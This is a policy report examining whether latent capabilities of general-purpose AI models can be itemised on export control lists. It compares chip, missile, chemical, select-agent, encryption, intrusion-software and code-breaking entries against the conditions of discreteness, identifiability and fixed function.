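# Why latent AI capabilities are hard to put on a control list

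## How control lists work and what an item must be like to be listed

A control list is an official list of goods, software and technology that people may transfer only with a licence, or not at all. Governments use these lists to keep weapons, and the things that help to make them, from reaching certain countries and buyers. Listed items include nerve agents, rocket motors, machine tools, encryption software and computer chips. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two AI models from the American company Anthropic, so it is now a practical question whether a state can also list an AI model's capabilities.

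The hard cases are latent capabilities, which are things a model can do that ordinary use or testing does not show and that appear only when someone works to bring them out. A chemist can establish what is in a flask, but it is much less clear that anyone can determine, when a model changes hands, everything it can do. How much this matters depends on what an item must be like for a list to work, and the existing lists are the best evidence on that.

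### The main lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now with 193 member states, bans chemical weapons. An annex sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 lists nerve agents, mustard gases and other substances with almost no civilian use. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which plastics makers need and which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. A chemical's schedule determines what a state must declare, which plants international inspectors visit and where a company may sell the chemical. The ban extends beyond the schedules to any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon.

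The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 states that dates from 1987, uses numerical thresholds. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member states, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on the lists by consensus. No treaty binds them, and each state has to write the lists into its own law, which can be slow. Some changes agreed at the 2019 meeting reached the American list only in March 2021, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021). The Bureau is the US Commerce Department office that runs most American export controls on dual-use goods.

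That American list is the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a classification number, in which the first digit gives the field and the letter after it gives the type of thing. Base's *ECCN 4E001* explains that 4 means computers and E means technology, in the sense of technical information. In 3A090, which comes up again below, 3 means electronics and A means finished equipment and components. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced AI models, but the Bureau never enforced that rule and removed the entry in November 2026.

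Under American law, an exporter may ship an item without a licence unless the regulations require one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*. An item can therefore have a classification number and still not need a licence. The exporter looks up why the item is on the list, for reasons such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism, and then checks the Bureau's *Commerce Country Chart*, a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control along the top. A cross where the two meet means that the exporter needs a licence, unless an exception in the regulations applies. Goods that fall under the regulations but match no entry are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported to most places without a licence.

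### Who classifies an item, and who checks

The exporter normally classifies its own product. It compares the product with the text of the entries, chooses a classification number, and applies for a licence if the number, the destination and the buyer together require one. It can ask the Bureau for an official ruling but usually does not have to, and it is responsible for any mistake in the number. After the product is classified, licensing officers read any application, customs officers can stop a shipment, and investigators can audit the seller's records or visit the buyer abroad.

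The wording of an entry matters a good deal under this arrangement, because the first person to apply it has a commercial interest in the answer. The arrangement also depends on exporters knowing that they are exporters. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that some companies and researchers who work with AI models may not know this. Brockmann adds that transfers of software are much harder for authorities to detect than transfers of goods, so they have to rely on audits and digital forensics to enforce the controls.

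### Controls on items, on users and on uses

A control list entry applies to an item based on what the item is. American law also controls items based on who will receive them or what the recipient will do with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how each of these controls could apply to AI.

End-user controls restrict exports to named recipients. The Bureau keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence, including goods that could otherwise be exported freely. According to CSET, the Bureau added the Chinese AI chip company Cambricon after alleging that the company had tried to obtain American goods to support China's military modernisation.

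End-use controls depend on what an item will be used for. Since the early 1990s, American rules have required a licence for any item, listed or unlisted, if the exporter has "knowledge" that it will help someone develop, produce or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Lawyers call this a catch-all control. Knowledge is defined more broadly here than in everyday use, so a high probability is enough, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. The Bureau can also require a licence for a particular transaction by informing the company that the transaction might serve such a purpose, even if the product normally needs no licence.

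These controls matter for AI because they do not require anyone to describe the dangerous thing in advance. However, an exporter can tell from the product alone that a licence is necessary only if the product is covered by a list entry.

### Three conditions

No treaty or regulation sets out in general terms what an item must be like before a state can list it. But ordinary entries share features that explain why they work, and each feature can be stated as a condition with a test.

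An item has to be discrete, meaning that it is clear what counts as one. The test is whether two competent people, given the same entry and the same shipment, would independently agree on how many listed items, or how much listed material, the shipment contains.

To be listed, an item must be identifiable, meaning that an exporter or inspector can recognise it on transfer. Someone with the item, its papers, and the instruments and time normally available at that point must be able to decide whether the entry covers it. They may not use knowledge of the buyer's plans, since that would turn the entry into an end-use control.

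An item's function must also be fixed, meaning that what makes it dangerous does not depend on what the recipient does next. Any item's harm depends partly on how it is used, since even a rifle harms nobody in a locked cupboard, so the test covers only the property for which the state listed the item. The function is not fixed if the recipient can later give that property to an item that lacked it at the border, or greatly increase it, while the item stays the same item. A border check can then clear something that becomes dangerous a week later.

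Sarin, a nerve agent on Schedule 1, passes all three tests about as well as anything can. The schedule describes a family of molecules by their structure and names sarin as an example, so a molecule's structure determines whether it is listed. Sarin can't be counted in units, as rifles can, but it can be weighed, and two chemists with the same flask will agree on the number of grams. The Convention lets a state hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for protective, medical and research purposes, and inspectors could not check that limit if they could not add up quantities.

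Sarin is a colourless liquid with no smell in pure form, so identifying it takes instruments. A gas chromatograph separates a sample into its components, and a mass spectrometer breaks each component into fragments and weighs them. The resulting pattern is then compared with a library of known patterns. The label on the drum matters very little, either to this test or to the American list's entries for chemicals. In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's continuously updated online text, an entry for a chemical applies to anything with the same structural formula, whatever its name or registry number, because different forms of one chemical can have different numbers. A seller therefore cannot get a substance off the list by renaming it.

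Sarin's function is also fixed. It kills by blocking an enzyme that the body needs to switch off nerve signals to the muscles, and any recipient who has sarin has a substance that does this. The way someone spreads it affects how many people it reaches, but the recipient's skill doesn't make the molecule more poisonous. Turning a harmless liquid into sarin takes a chemical reaction, not just an instruction, and the result is a different substance that the schedules list or leave out separately. The condition fits less neatly for the ingredients on the schedules, which are listed because of the reaction that a recipient might carry out with them. The next section examines other entries that also cover items with a variable function.

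### A numerical entry worked through

Most entries on the Commerce Control List set a number that an engineer can measure or calculate, rather than naming a substance. The entry for advanced computer chips, 3A090, shows how much drafting this takes. It is also the entry closest to AI, because companies train and run large models on these chips.

Paragraph a of the entry covers chips with a "total processing performance", or TPP, of 4800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1600 if they pack that performance into a small enough area, specifically if TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres comes to 5.92 or more. (For a chip at exactly 1600, that means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less.) The formula is:

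TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and most of a neural network's computation consists of this step. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their datasheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it stops a chip from scoring high merely because it works with very short, imprecise numbers. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

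Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, makes a good example. Nvidia's datasheet gives it 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its input. The entry excludes the shortcut and counts only dense calculation, which halves the figure to 1,979. Because the datasheet already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, 1,979 is 2 × MacTOPS, and MacTOPS is 989.5. So:

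TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The H200 is therefore about 3.3 times over the threshold. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, and its TPP is still 15,832. With 64-bit numbers it manages about 67 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of 4,288, below the 4800 threshold. Under the entry's technical notes, the highest value at any bit length counts, so an exporter can't use the 64-bit figure.

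The threshold of 4800 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 notice on chip controls and in its short February correction, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It was still in the official text on 12 August 2026. The Bureau then rewrote much of the surrounding law in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. That rule rescinded a worldwide licence requirement for these chips and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It uses 3A090 as its reference point, and a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the threshold. The threshold that determines which chips are listed therefore appears to be unchanged.

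The entry passes the test for discreteness because a chip is a physical object and the notes explain how to treat one that contains several processors. Identifying a chip can be hard, because a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know what a given chip can do, and its customer may have reasons to understate it. The Bureau therefore reversed the burden of proof. When such a factory exports an advanced logic chip, the law presumes that 3A090.a covers the chip unless the factory shows otherwise. The factory could do this with a datasheet from a designer whom the Bureau had approved or authorised or, under certain conditions, by showing that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrowed these routes for designers in some countries.

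For sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires independent testing. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It named the H200 as one of these chips, which agrees with the calculation above. In return, a laboratory in the United States with no financial interest in any party to the sale must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the performance that the exporter stated. These chips are identifiable because an outsider with the right equipment can check the number in the entry before the goods leave.

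Of the conditions for listing, fixed function is the one a chip seems least likely to meet, because chips are among the most general-purpose products. The same H200 can help to forecast the weather or to design a warhead. But the state listed it for its speed, which is fixed at the factory. The entry uses TPP, which is based on the chip's theoretical peak. A buyer's programming affects how much of that peak the chip reaches, but cannot raise it. A buyer can still get more computing power by purchasing more chips, which the Bureau addresses with an end-use control. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equivalent to 758 H200s, to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

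### Parameters that move

A number in an entry is a policy choice, and officials revise it when technology or politics changes. The first version of the chip entry, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, was just over the threshold for calculating speed. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for the Chinese market that calculated at the same speed but had a slower connection, so the entry did not cover it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then replaced the original criteria and dropped connection speed, as the National Law Review reported at the time.

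In a more recent case, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed US controls on drones. Until August 2026, whether national security controls applied to a drone depended on how long it could stay in the air and, for some models, whether it could fly steadily in strong gusts of wind. The controls began at an endurance of 30 minutes. The Bureau's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) raised that to three hours from 13 August and dropped the wind criterion. Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026) explains that drones that fly for less than three hours stay on the list only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporting them to most destinations requires no licence. Controls on military end uses and end users still apply to them.

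The export controls on drones changed between 12 and 13 August, though the drones themselves did not. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) traces the change to a presidential order of June 2025 on promoting American drones. *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the aim as bringing the controls into line with commercial technology, including drones that buyers can now get from other countries. People can disagree with that judgement and still agree on whether a particular drone flies for two hours or four, because the Wassenaar entry on drones, the model for the American one, specifies that flying time is measured in a standard atmosphere, at sea level, with no wind. A buyer can fit a bigger battery later, so what a drone can do is only approximately fixed. Still, the battery adds weight, and an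 engineer can estimate how much extra flying time it could give.

A control list entry can work even when people disagree considerably about where the threshold should be, as long as everyone who applies it gets the same result when they measure the same item. An entry for AI capabilities would need agreed reference conditions for testing, equivalent to the standard atmosphere.

### AI models, and the argument against listing what they can do

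An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Its design, or architecture, is often public. Its usefulness comes from its weights, which are numbers that training algorithms adjust little by little until the outputs improve, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains. Someone who has the architecture and the weights has the working model. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and it takes several forms. A user can write a better prompt, the text that goes into the model. A programmer can build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can search, run code and correct its own mistakes. An engineer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually with far less computation than the original training took. Of these, only fine-tuning changes the weights. For the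 purposes of control, a model's capability is what it can do under the best elicitation available within a stated budget.

Existing lists cover some AI models indirectly, through other listed items. According to Brockmann, an exporter may need a licence for software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and for technical information "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A model that a missile maker trained on its own data to guide its own missile could well meet such a test. But a model that can write a poem, debug a program and explain organic chemistry is not specially designed for any listed item, even if it would be a great help with several of them. Brockmann suggests new entries for particular sensitive kinds of AI, such as facial recognition systems, with technical parameters to make classification easier. That might work for a system with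 one job, because an examiner can measure how well it does that job. It might not work for a general-purpose model, where the worry is about some of the many things the model might turn out to be able to do.

The case against listing those things runs as follows:

1. A state can put something on a control list as an item only if it is discrete, identifiable on transfer and fixed in function.
2. The capabilities of a general-purpose AI model are not discrete. There is no agreed way to say where one capability ends and the next begins, or what counts as having one.
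3. They are not identifiable on transfer. Neither the weights nor a test in the time available shows everything that the model can do.
4. They are not fixed in function. What a recipient can get out of the model depends on the prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning that the recipient applies afterwards.
5. Therefore a state cannot itemise the capabilities of general-purpose AI models on a control list.

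If the first premise is true as stated, any one of the next three is enough for the conclusion, so the first premise deserves the most suspicion. It is a strong claim that an item can be listed only if it meets all three conditions, and the chip and drone entries already suggest that regulators tolerate some imprecision and work around it. If the conditions merely make listing easier, it follows at most that a list of capabilities would work badly, and it then matters how badly and compared with what. The argument also concerns capabilities, not models. A state can certainly list a particular model by name, although it would still have to decide which altered copies the name covers.

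The sections that follow test each premise in turn, beginning with the first, against entries for items whose functions are hidden or adjustable.

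## Existing list entries for items with hidden or adjustable functions

Control lists already include items that are not discrete, not identifiable on transfer, or not fixed in function. Examples are rockets, whose range depends on the payload their owner chooses after delivery; molecules that nobody has ever made; and microbes whose danger nobody can determine from their genes. Some of these entries work well and others have caused years of trouble. The differences between them show how far a workable entry depends on these three properties.

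### Rockets and their maximum range

The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has two thresholds, a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres. A missile flies farther with a lighter payload, so a seller can make its range look short by quoting the range with a heavy payload.

To deal with this, the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the greatest distance that a system can travel in stable flight with full tanks, measured over the surface of the Earth. The exporter has to assume the trajectory that takes a rocket farthest or, for a drone, a one-way trip at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. Operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link do not count, so a drone that its pilot can control only within 100 kilometres may still have a range of 400 kilometres.

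Payload is the total mass that the system can carry or deliver and does not use to stay in flight. The boundary between a missile and its load is not obvious, so the members agreed on a definition for each type of vehicle, which the annex sets out. On a cruise missile, for instance, decoys and jammers count as payload if removing them would not damage the structure.

They also defined "capable of", the phrase that ties a rocket or drone to the two thresholds. An item is capable of something if it is suitable for that purpose, even if nobody has configured or modified it accordingly. An ability therefore counts even if the owner has never used it. The annex gives the example of a memory circuit built to military specifications, which is capable of operating in a guidance system whatever its maker sold it for.

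When governments review an export, they have to take account of the trade-off between range and payload. An invented rocket shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that its structure and engine weigh 1,500 kilograms, that it burns 2,400 kilograms of propellant, that its exhaust leaves at 2,300 metres per second, and that the seller advertises a load of 1,000 kilograms. The rocket equation gives the speed that it gains:

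speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after the burn)

With the advertised load, the rocket's speed is 2,300 × ln(4,900 ÷ 2,500), or about 1,548 metres per second. Without air, a projectile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance of speed² ÷ 9.81, which is 244 kilometres here, so the rocket appears to fall outside the strictest category. If the buyer loads only 500 kilograms, the speed rises to 2,300 × ln(4,400 ÷ 2,000), or about 1,813 metres per second, and the range rises to 335 kilometres, so the same rocket meets both thresholds.

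With no load, the formula gives 492 kilometres. A real rocket would fall short of all three figures because air resistance and gravity slow it during the burn. The buyer can choose any load, but the engine and propellant still limit the range, and an engineer can calculate that limit from the design without launching anything. The entry works for an adjustable function because of this upper bound, and nobody knows how to calculate an equivalent for an AI model.

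A buyer could still alter the rocket itself. The regime partly accounts for this in software, since approval of an export also covers later software that fixes defects in the item, but only if the fix does not otherwise improve what the item can do.

### Families of chemicals

Nobody can adjust a molecule's function in this way, but it can be hard to tell whether a given molecule is on a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention's entry for sarin describes a molecular core and the range of chemical groups that can attach to it. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 1 Chemicals* gives soman, a related nerve agent, as a second example. The entry covers more than two million chemicals, according to *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023).

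Some of these chemicals do not exist yet, so nobody can have tested how poisonous they are. The entry therefore uses chemical structure as a proxy for danger. It will include some molecules that would make poor weapons, but a weapons programme cannot escape the schedule by changing a few atoms.

Family entries are hard to apply at the border. A customs officer usually has a name on a document and perhaps a registry number, which the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to each known substance, but a family entry need not contain either. Variants of a chemical, such as its salts, also add to the registry numbers an officer would have to check. Costanzi and colleagues cite a Schedule 2 family of nerve-agent ingredients that has ten basic molecules but 84 known chemicals once these variants are included.

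The Australia Group, an informal body of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological weapons materials, lists its 89 controlled ingredients individually. Officers can use such a list without a chemistry degree, but it leaves gaps. The group listed an ingredient for the nerve agent VX but not a closely related chemical from which chemists can make two similar agents. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared 25 tons of the unlisted chemical. Costanzi and colleagues suggest that Syria may have turned to it after having trouble buying the ingredient for VX.

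The Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed, show how long it can take to update a control list. In March 2018 attackers used one of them in Salisbury, England, in an attempt to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover that agent. In late 2019 the Convention's members agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1, two of which describe large families of Novichoks. According to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedules*, the additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The attack was still illegal, because the Convention's ban is not limited to the schedules, but until the entries took effect the agent was not subject to the declarations and inspections that listing brings.

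The Australia Group then added 24 Novichok ingredients, again listing each one individually. It left out some related chemicals, including four that had no registry number because no chemist had ever reported making them.

Costanzi and colleagues have built a prototype database to close the gap between the two kinds of list. An officer types in a name or registry number, and within seconds the software converts it into a structure, treats all variants of the chemical as the same, and compares the result with the listed chemicals and families. It fails when it cannot convert the name or number into a structure, and it can't detect a false label. But an officer who knows no chemistry can use it to apply a family entry, because a chemical's structure determines whether it belongs to the family, and a computer can check that.

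### Genomes, which nobody can fully read

Model weights are more like a genome than like a molecule such as sarin. A laboratory can sequence a microbe's entire genome and still not know what the microbe will do to a person. Yet the United States has a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, called select agents, and requires background checks for people who work with them. In 2006 a federal advisory board proposed an expert study of whether the government could replace the list of names with a system that predicts danger from genetic sequences.

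The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), distinguishes classification from prediction. Classification means deciding whether a new sequence belongs with a known agent by checking how many of the agent's essential parts are present and how closely each resembles the original. The committee behind the report considered this feasible with the technology of the time. Prediction means working out from the sequence alone whether an organism will cause disease and spread. The committee concluded that this was impossible and would remain so for the foreseeable future, perhaps for more than a century.

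The committee reasoned that function becomes harder to predict as more things interact. The function of a single protein is the easiest to predict, followed by that of a group of proteins that act together, and then that of a whole organism on its own in a controlled environment. The ability to cause disease is the hardest to predict because it comes from two or more organisms interacting in nature. The committee also pointed out that officials list an agent partly because of public perception, economic damage or a lack of treatments, none of which is in the DNA. It considered actual experience with an agent the only reliable predictor of its danger.

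The select agent list nevertheless works, because it does not depend on prediction. Scientists study a new agent before officials decide whether to list it. The National Research Council describes how a listed agent's name and legal status then pass with the sample from a registered sender to a registered recipient. The recipient knows what is in the tube mainly because of the paperwork, so an item can be identifiable on transfer even if an inspector could not establish its dangerous properties by examining it. The committee accepted that this approach does nothing about an agent that nobody has encountered yet.

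Parts of this picture have changed since 2010. Software can now predict the shapes of most single proteins well. The committee had argued that people who cannot predict what a genome does cannot design a new one. In September 2025, however, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model trained on DNA had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some worked. The researchers started from a known virus, most of the designs they tested failed, and they had to grow the viruses to find out which ones worked. This falls far short of predicting a microbe's danger to humans from its genome with the certainty that a criminal law needs. For companies that make DNA to order, draft US guidance also extended screening from listed organisms to "sequences of concern" from unlisted ones.

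### Encryption and its "functional capacity"

The American entries for encryption are the clearest case of a state listing software for what it can do. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, the government controls this software because of its "functional capacity" to encrypt information, not because of any ideas the code may convey. By default, exports to every destination except Canada require a licence, although an exception covers most products.

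Two features of encryption make it possible to put on a control list. First, its strength can be measured by the length of the secret key. The main entry applies to symmetric encryption, in which both sides share one key, when the key is longer than 56 bits. Second, programmers put encryption into a product on purpose, so the exporter knows it is there.

The rules also deal with encryption that is present but dormant. In a flowchart from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2017), the encryption counts if the customer can use it without "cryptographic activation", a secure unlocking step that the manufacturer controls, or if someone has already activated it. This rule for a latent function works because the manufacturer knows what is locked and who can unlock it.

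Encryption can also be a minor part of a product that does something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a car whose only strong encryption is in a built-in mobile phone. The main entry does not cover the car, because secure calls are not the car's primary function and the phone alone would qualify for the rule that excludes mass-market products from that entry.

The encryption entries have lasted partly because the government has removed so much from them. It can list encryption, but it no longer tries to keep it from most people. Mass-market products move to a more lightly controlled category. Publicly available source code is outside the regulations, although anyone who publishes code for non-standard encryption has to notify the authorities.

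### The dispute over intrusion software

Unlike encryption software, which does the same thing for everyone, hacking tools can attack a computer or test its defences, depending on who uses them. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls relating to "intrusion software". The US Bureau of Industry and Security currently defines this as software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protections. The software must also extract or alter data, or divert a program so that it runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and several other kinds of ordinary technical tools.

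The entries cover the products that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and the technical information needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. Even so, the first American attempt to put them into law failed. The proposed rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015) would have required exporters to submit a letter explaining their products' technical capabilities. Many of the almost 300 comments on the rule objected that the entries covered more than their drafters had intended, that legitimate security work would need too many licences, and that the control on technical information could cripple research into software flaws (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Information Security Controls*, 2021).

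The United States dropped the proposal and went back to Wassenaar, whose members agreed in December 2017 to narrow the wording to tools for "command and control". They also excluded technical information that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and products that only deliver ordinary software updates. The Bureau published its new rule in October 2021. Mayer Brown (2022), a law firm, reports that the rule took effect on 7 March 2022 and that the final version followed on 26 May, more than eight years after the original agreement.

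The rule also created an exception that lets exporters send these products to most destinations without a licence. An exporter loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's permission. Examining the software could not reveal that intended use. The Bureau expected the exception to cover about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries, and only about 50 to need a licence. The entry does function, but it relies mostly on exemptions and on conditions on users and uses, and little on its description of the item. The government already controls unlisted items in this way.

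### A short-lived entry for AI software

On 6 January 2020 the Bureau listed a type of AI software under the number 0D521. The software trains neural networks to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. The full text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) sets four conditions, and a product has to meet all of them:

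- It has a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to create examples of what the network should and should not find.
- It adjusts the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples so that they vary less.
- It trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, on the examples.
- It uses the trained network to find the objects by matching their pattern of rotation.

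An exporter can check these conditions against the product's manual and be fairly certain of the answer, because the entry is narrow. A program that did the same job through typed commands instead of a graphical interface would seem to fall outside it. The entry covers the software that trains the network, but a trained network on its own would not meet the description.

0D521 belonged to a temporary series whose entries last one year, with two possible one-year extensions while the United States asks its partners to adopt the same control. Any further extension requires a special decision by a senior official. The Bureau used both ordinary extensions, explaining that Wassenaar had not formally met in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not had enough time to discuss the proposal in 2021. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020)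 explained that without a renewal or a permanent entry, the software would become EAR99, the lowest level of control.

The entry apparently lapsed before other countries adopted it. In June 2026, the official table in the Department of Commerce's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave 6 January 2023 as the date of the change to EAR99, with no amendment after January 2022. The entry shows that officials can describe AI software that does one job in one way, but because it seems to have lapsed so early, it is weak evidence about whether such an entry protects anything.

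### "Specially designed" and "required"

Existing entries mostly cover AI models indirectly, through other listed items, and two tests usually decide whether they do.

American regulators decide whether an item is "specially designed" in two steps. They first catch an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in an entry, or if it is a part or software for use with a listed product. They then release certain parts and software, including any that the maker developed for general purposes without knowing of a particular product or type of product they would go into. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates the first step with a garage door opener. One entry covers devices specially designed to set off explosives electrically. Someone could use the opener's coded electrical signal to do this, but the opener is not specially designed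 for it because its short range and simple coding are not properties that make a good detonator.

The MTCR's definition of "specially designed" is stricter. An item is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use, so no general-purpose model would meet the definition.

"Required" applies mainly to technical information. In the Bureau's example, a product is on the list if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A factory using production methods A, B and C can make a product that runs at only 399 megahertz, but adding D and E brings it to 400. Only D and E are "required", because they are peculiarly responsible for crossing the threshold, even though the factory uses all five.

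A general-purpose model tends to fail both tests. Its developer had no listed product in mind, so the release for general-purpose software would probably apply. The "required" test covers only the portion of the information that makes the difference. A model may be able to explain methods D and E, but no exporter can point to the portion of the weights that contains them. But if the model writes out an explanation of D and E, that text could well be "required" information, unless it is already public.

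It is easier to establish that a specialised model is "specially designed", partly because many arms producers build their own data sets. SIPRI suggests that exporters look for signs of intention at each stage of a model's development, such as how developers selected and labelled the training data. National authorities differ, however, in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", and a buyer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model on missile data may turn it into "specially modified" software after export. These tests sensibly exclude ordinary items such as screws and garage door openers, but they also exclude general-purpose software that is useful for weapons.

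### Code-breaking and the models of late 2026

Entry 5A004 is a harder case, because it lists a function that general-purpose models have recently shown. It covers systems, equipment and components for defeating, weakening or bypassing information security, including those "designed or modified" to perform cryptanalytic functions (code-breaking). The Bureau defines cryptanalysis as the analysis of a cryptographic system, or of its inputs and outputs, to derive secret values or sensitive data. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) created the entry by moving an older paragraph out of the main encryption entry.

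In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of public-key cryptography. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) describes one as a way around older protections for digital signatures. The other concerns factoring such keys in bulk, which means finding the prime numbers behind them. Anyone who has a key's primes can work out the secret key.

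OpenAI and Anthropic also told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), in which they did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

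Whether 5A004 covers models like these is a matter of interpretation, and this report offers analysis, not a ruling by the Bureau. The words "designed or modified" probably do not cover them. The phrase is looser than "specially designed". Under the MTCR annex, which does not govern 5A004 but is a useful comparison, a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile still counts even though it can pump other corrosive liquids. So a model's many other uses would not take it out of the entry. But someone must still have given the model the relevant properties for the controlled use. A developer who trains a model to be good at mathematics and programming in general, and later discovers that it can break a code, has not designed it to break codes.

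Whether an AI system counts as "modified" for code-breaking could depend on the set-up. If researchers give a model special tools and instructions for attacking encryption, the resulting system may well be "modified" for that purpose, even if the model inside it is not. Fine-tuning on code-breaking problems would bring the model itself much closer to being covered by the entry. The wording does not settle whether a model is covered if its ordinary training included a few such problems among many thousands of tasks.

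The companion entry for software complicates this. The Bureau of Industry and Security places software corresponding to 5A004 in entry 5D002.c, and the Wassenaar wording for that paragraph includes software "performing or simulating the functions of" the listed equipment. Read literally, this would cover a model that breaks codes, whatever its designer intended. The same reading might also cover ordinary mathematical software that can factor numbers, which is a good reason for the Bureau to reject it. It would also mean that a code-breaking model had been on the list since its training ended, before anyone knew it could break codes. Its developer could not have classified it correctly, and other models with the same undiscovered ability would be on the list today.

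The findings are easier to classify than the models. A method for recovering secret keys is technical information, and if it makes a code-breaking system succeed, it is plausibly "required" for that system. It would then fall under 5E002, the matching entry for technology, until someone published it, because published technology is generally outside the regulations.

### A weaker first premise

States already list items that are discrete only by convention, that nobody can identify without records or software, or that their owners can adjust, so the first premise is false as stated. A weaker version still holds, namely that a state can usefully list such an item only if the parties to a transfer can establish a fact about it that determines whether the entry applies and is a reasonable guide to the danger. Calculated maximum range, molecular structure and documented origin are such facts.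 The drafters of the intrusion software entries had no such fact to separate attack from defence, so they had to rely on users and purposes.

Control lists already include items with hidden or adjustable functions, so showing that a model's capabilities are blurred, hidden or adjustable is not enough to make the case against listing them. Opponents of listing also have to show that nothing an exporter can establish about a model, such as its identity, its test results or the amount of computation used to train it, can serve as a proxy for its capabilities.

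## What counts as one model and what crosses a border

With an AI model, unlike a drum of sarin, people can dispute whether an altered version is still the same item and whether a customer abroad has received it. An exporter may need a laboratory to identify sarin, but half a drum of it is still sarin. By contrast, anyone with a model's weights can shrink, retrain or blend them, and someone who has never had the weights can train another model to imitate the first. Most users of a closed-weight model never receive it. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

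### Copies and descendants

An exact copy of a model is easy to identify by its hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A list entry could print the hash of the listed file, and an exporter could check for a match in minutes.

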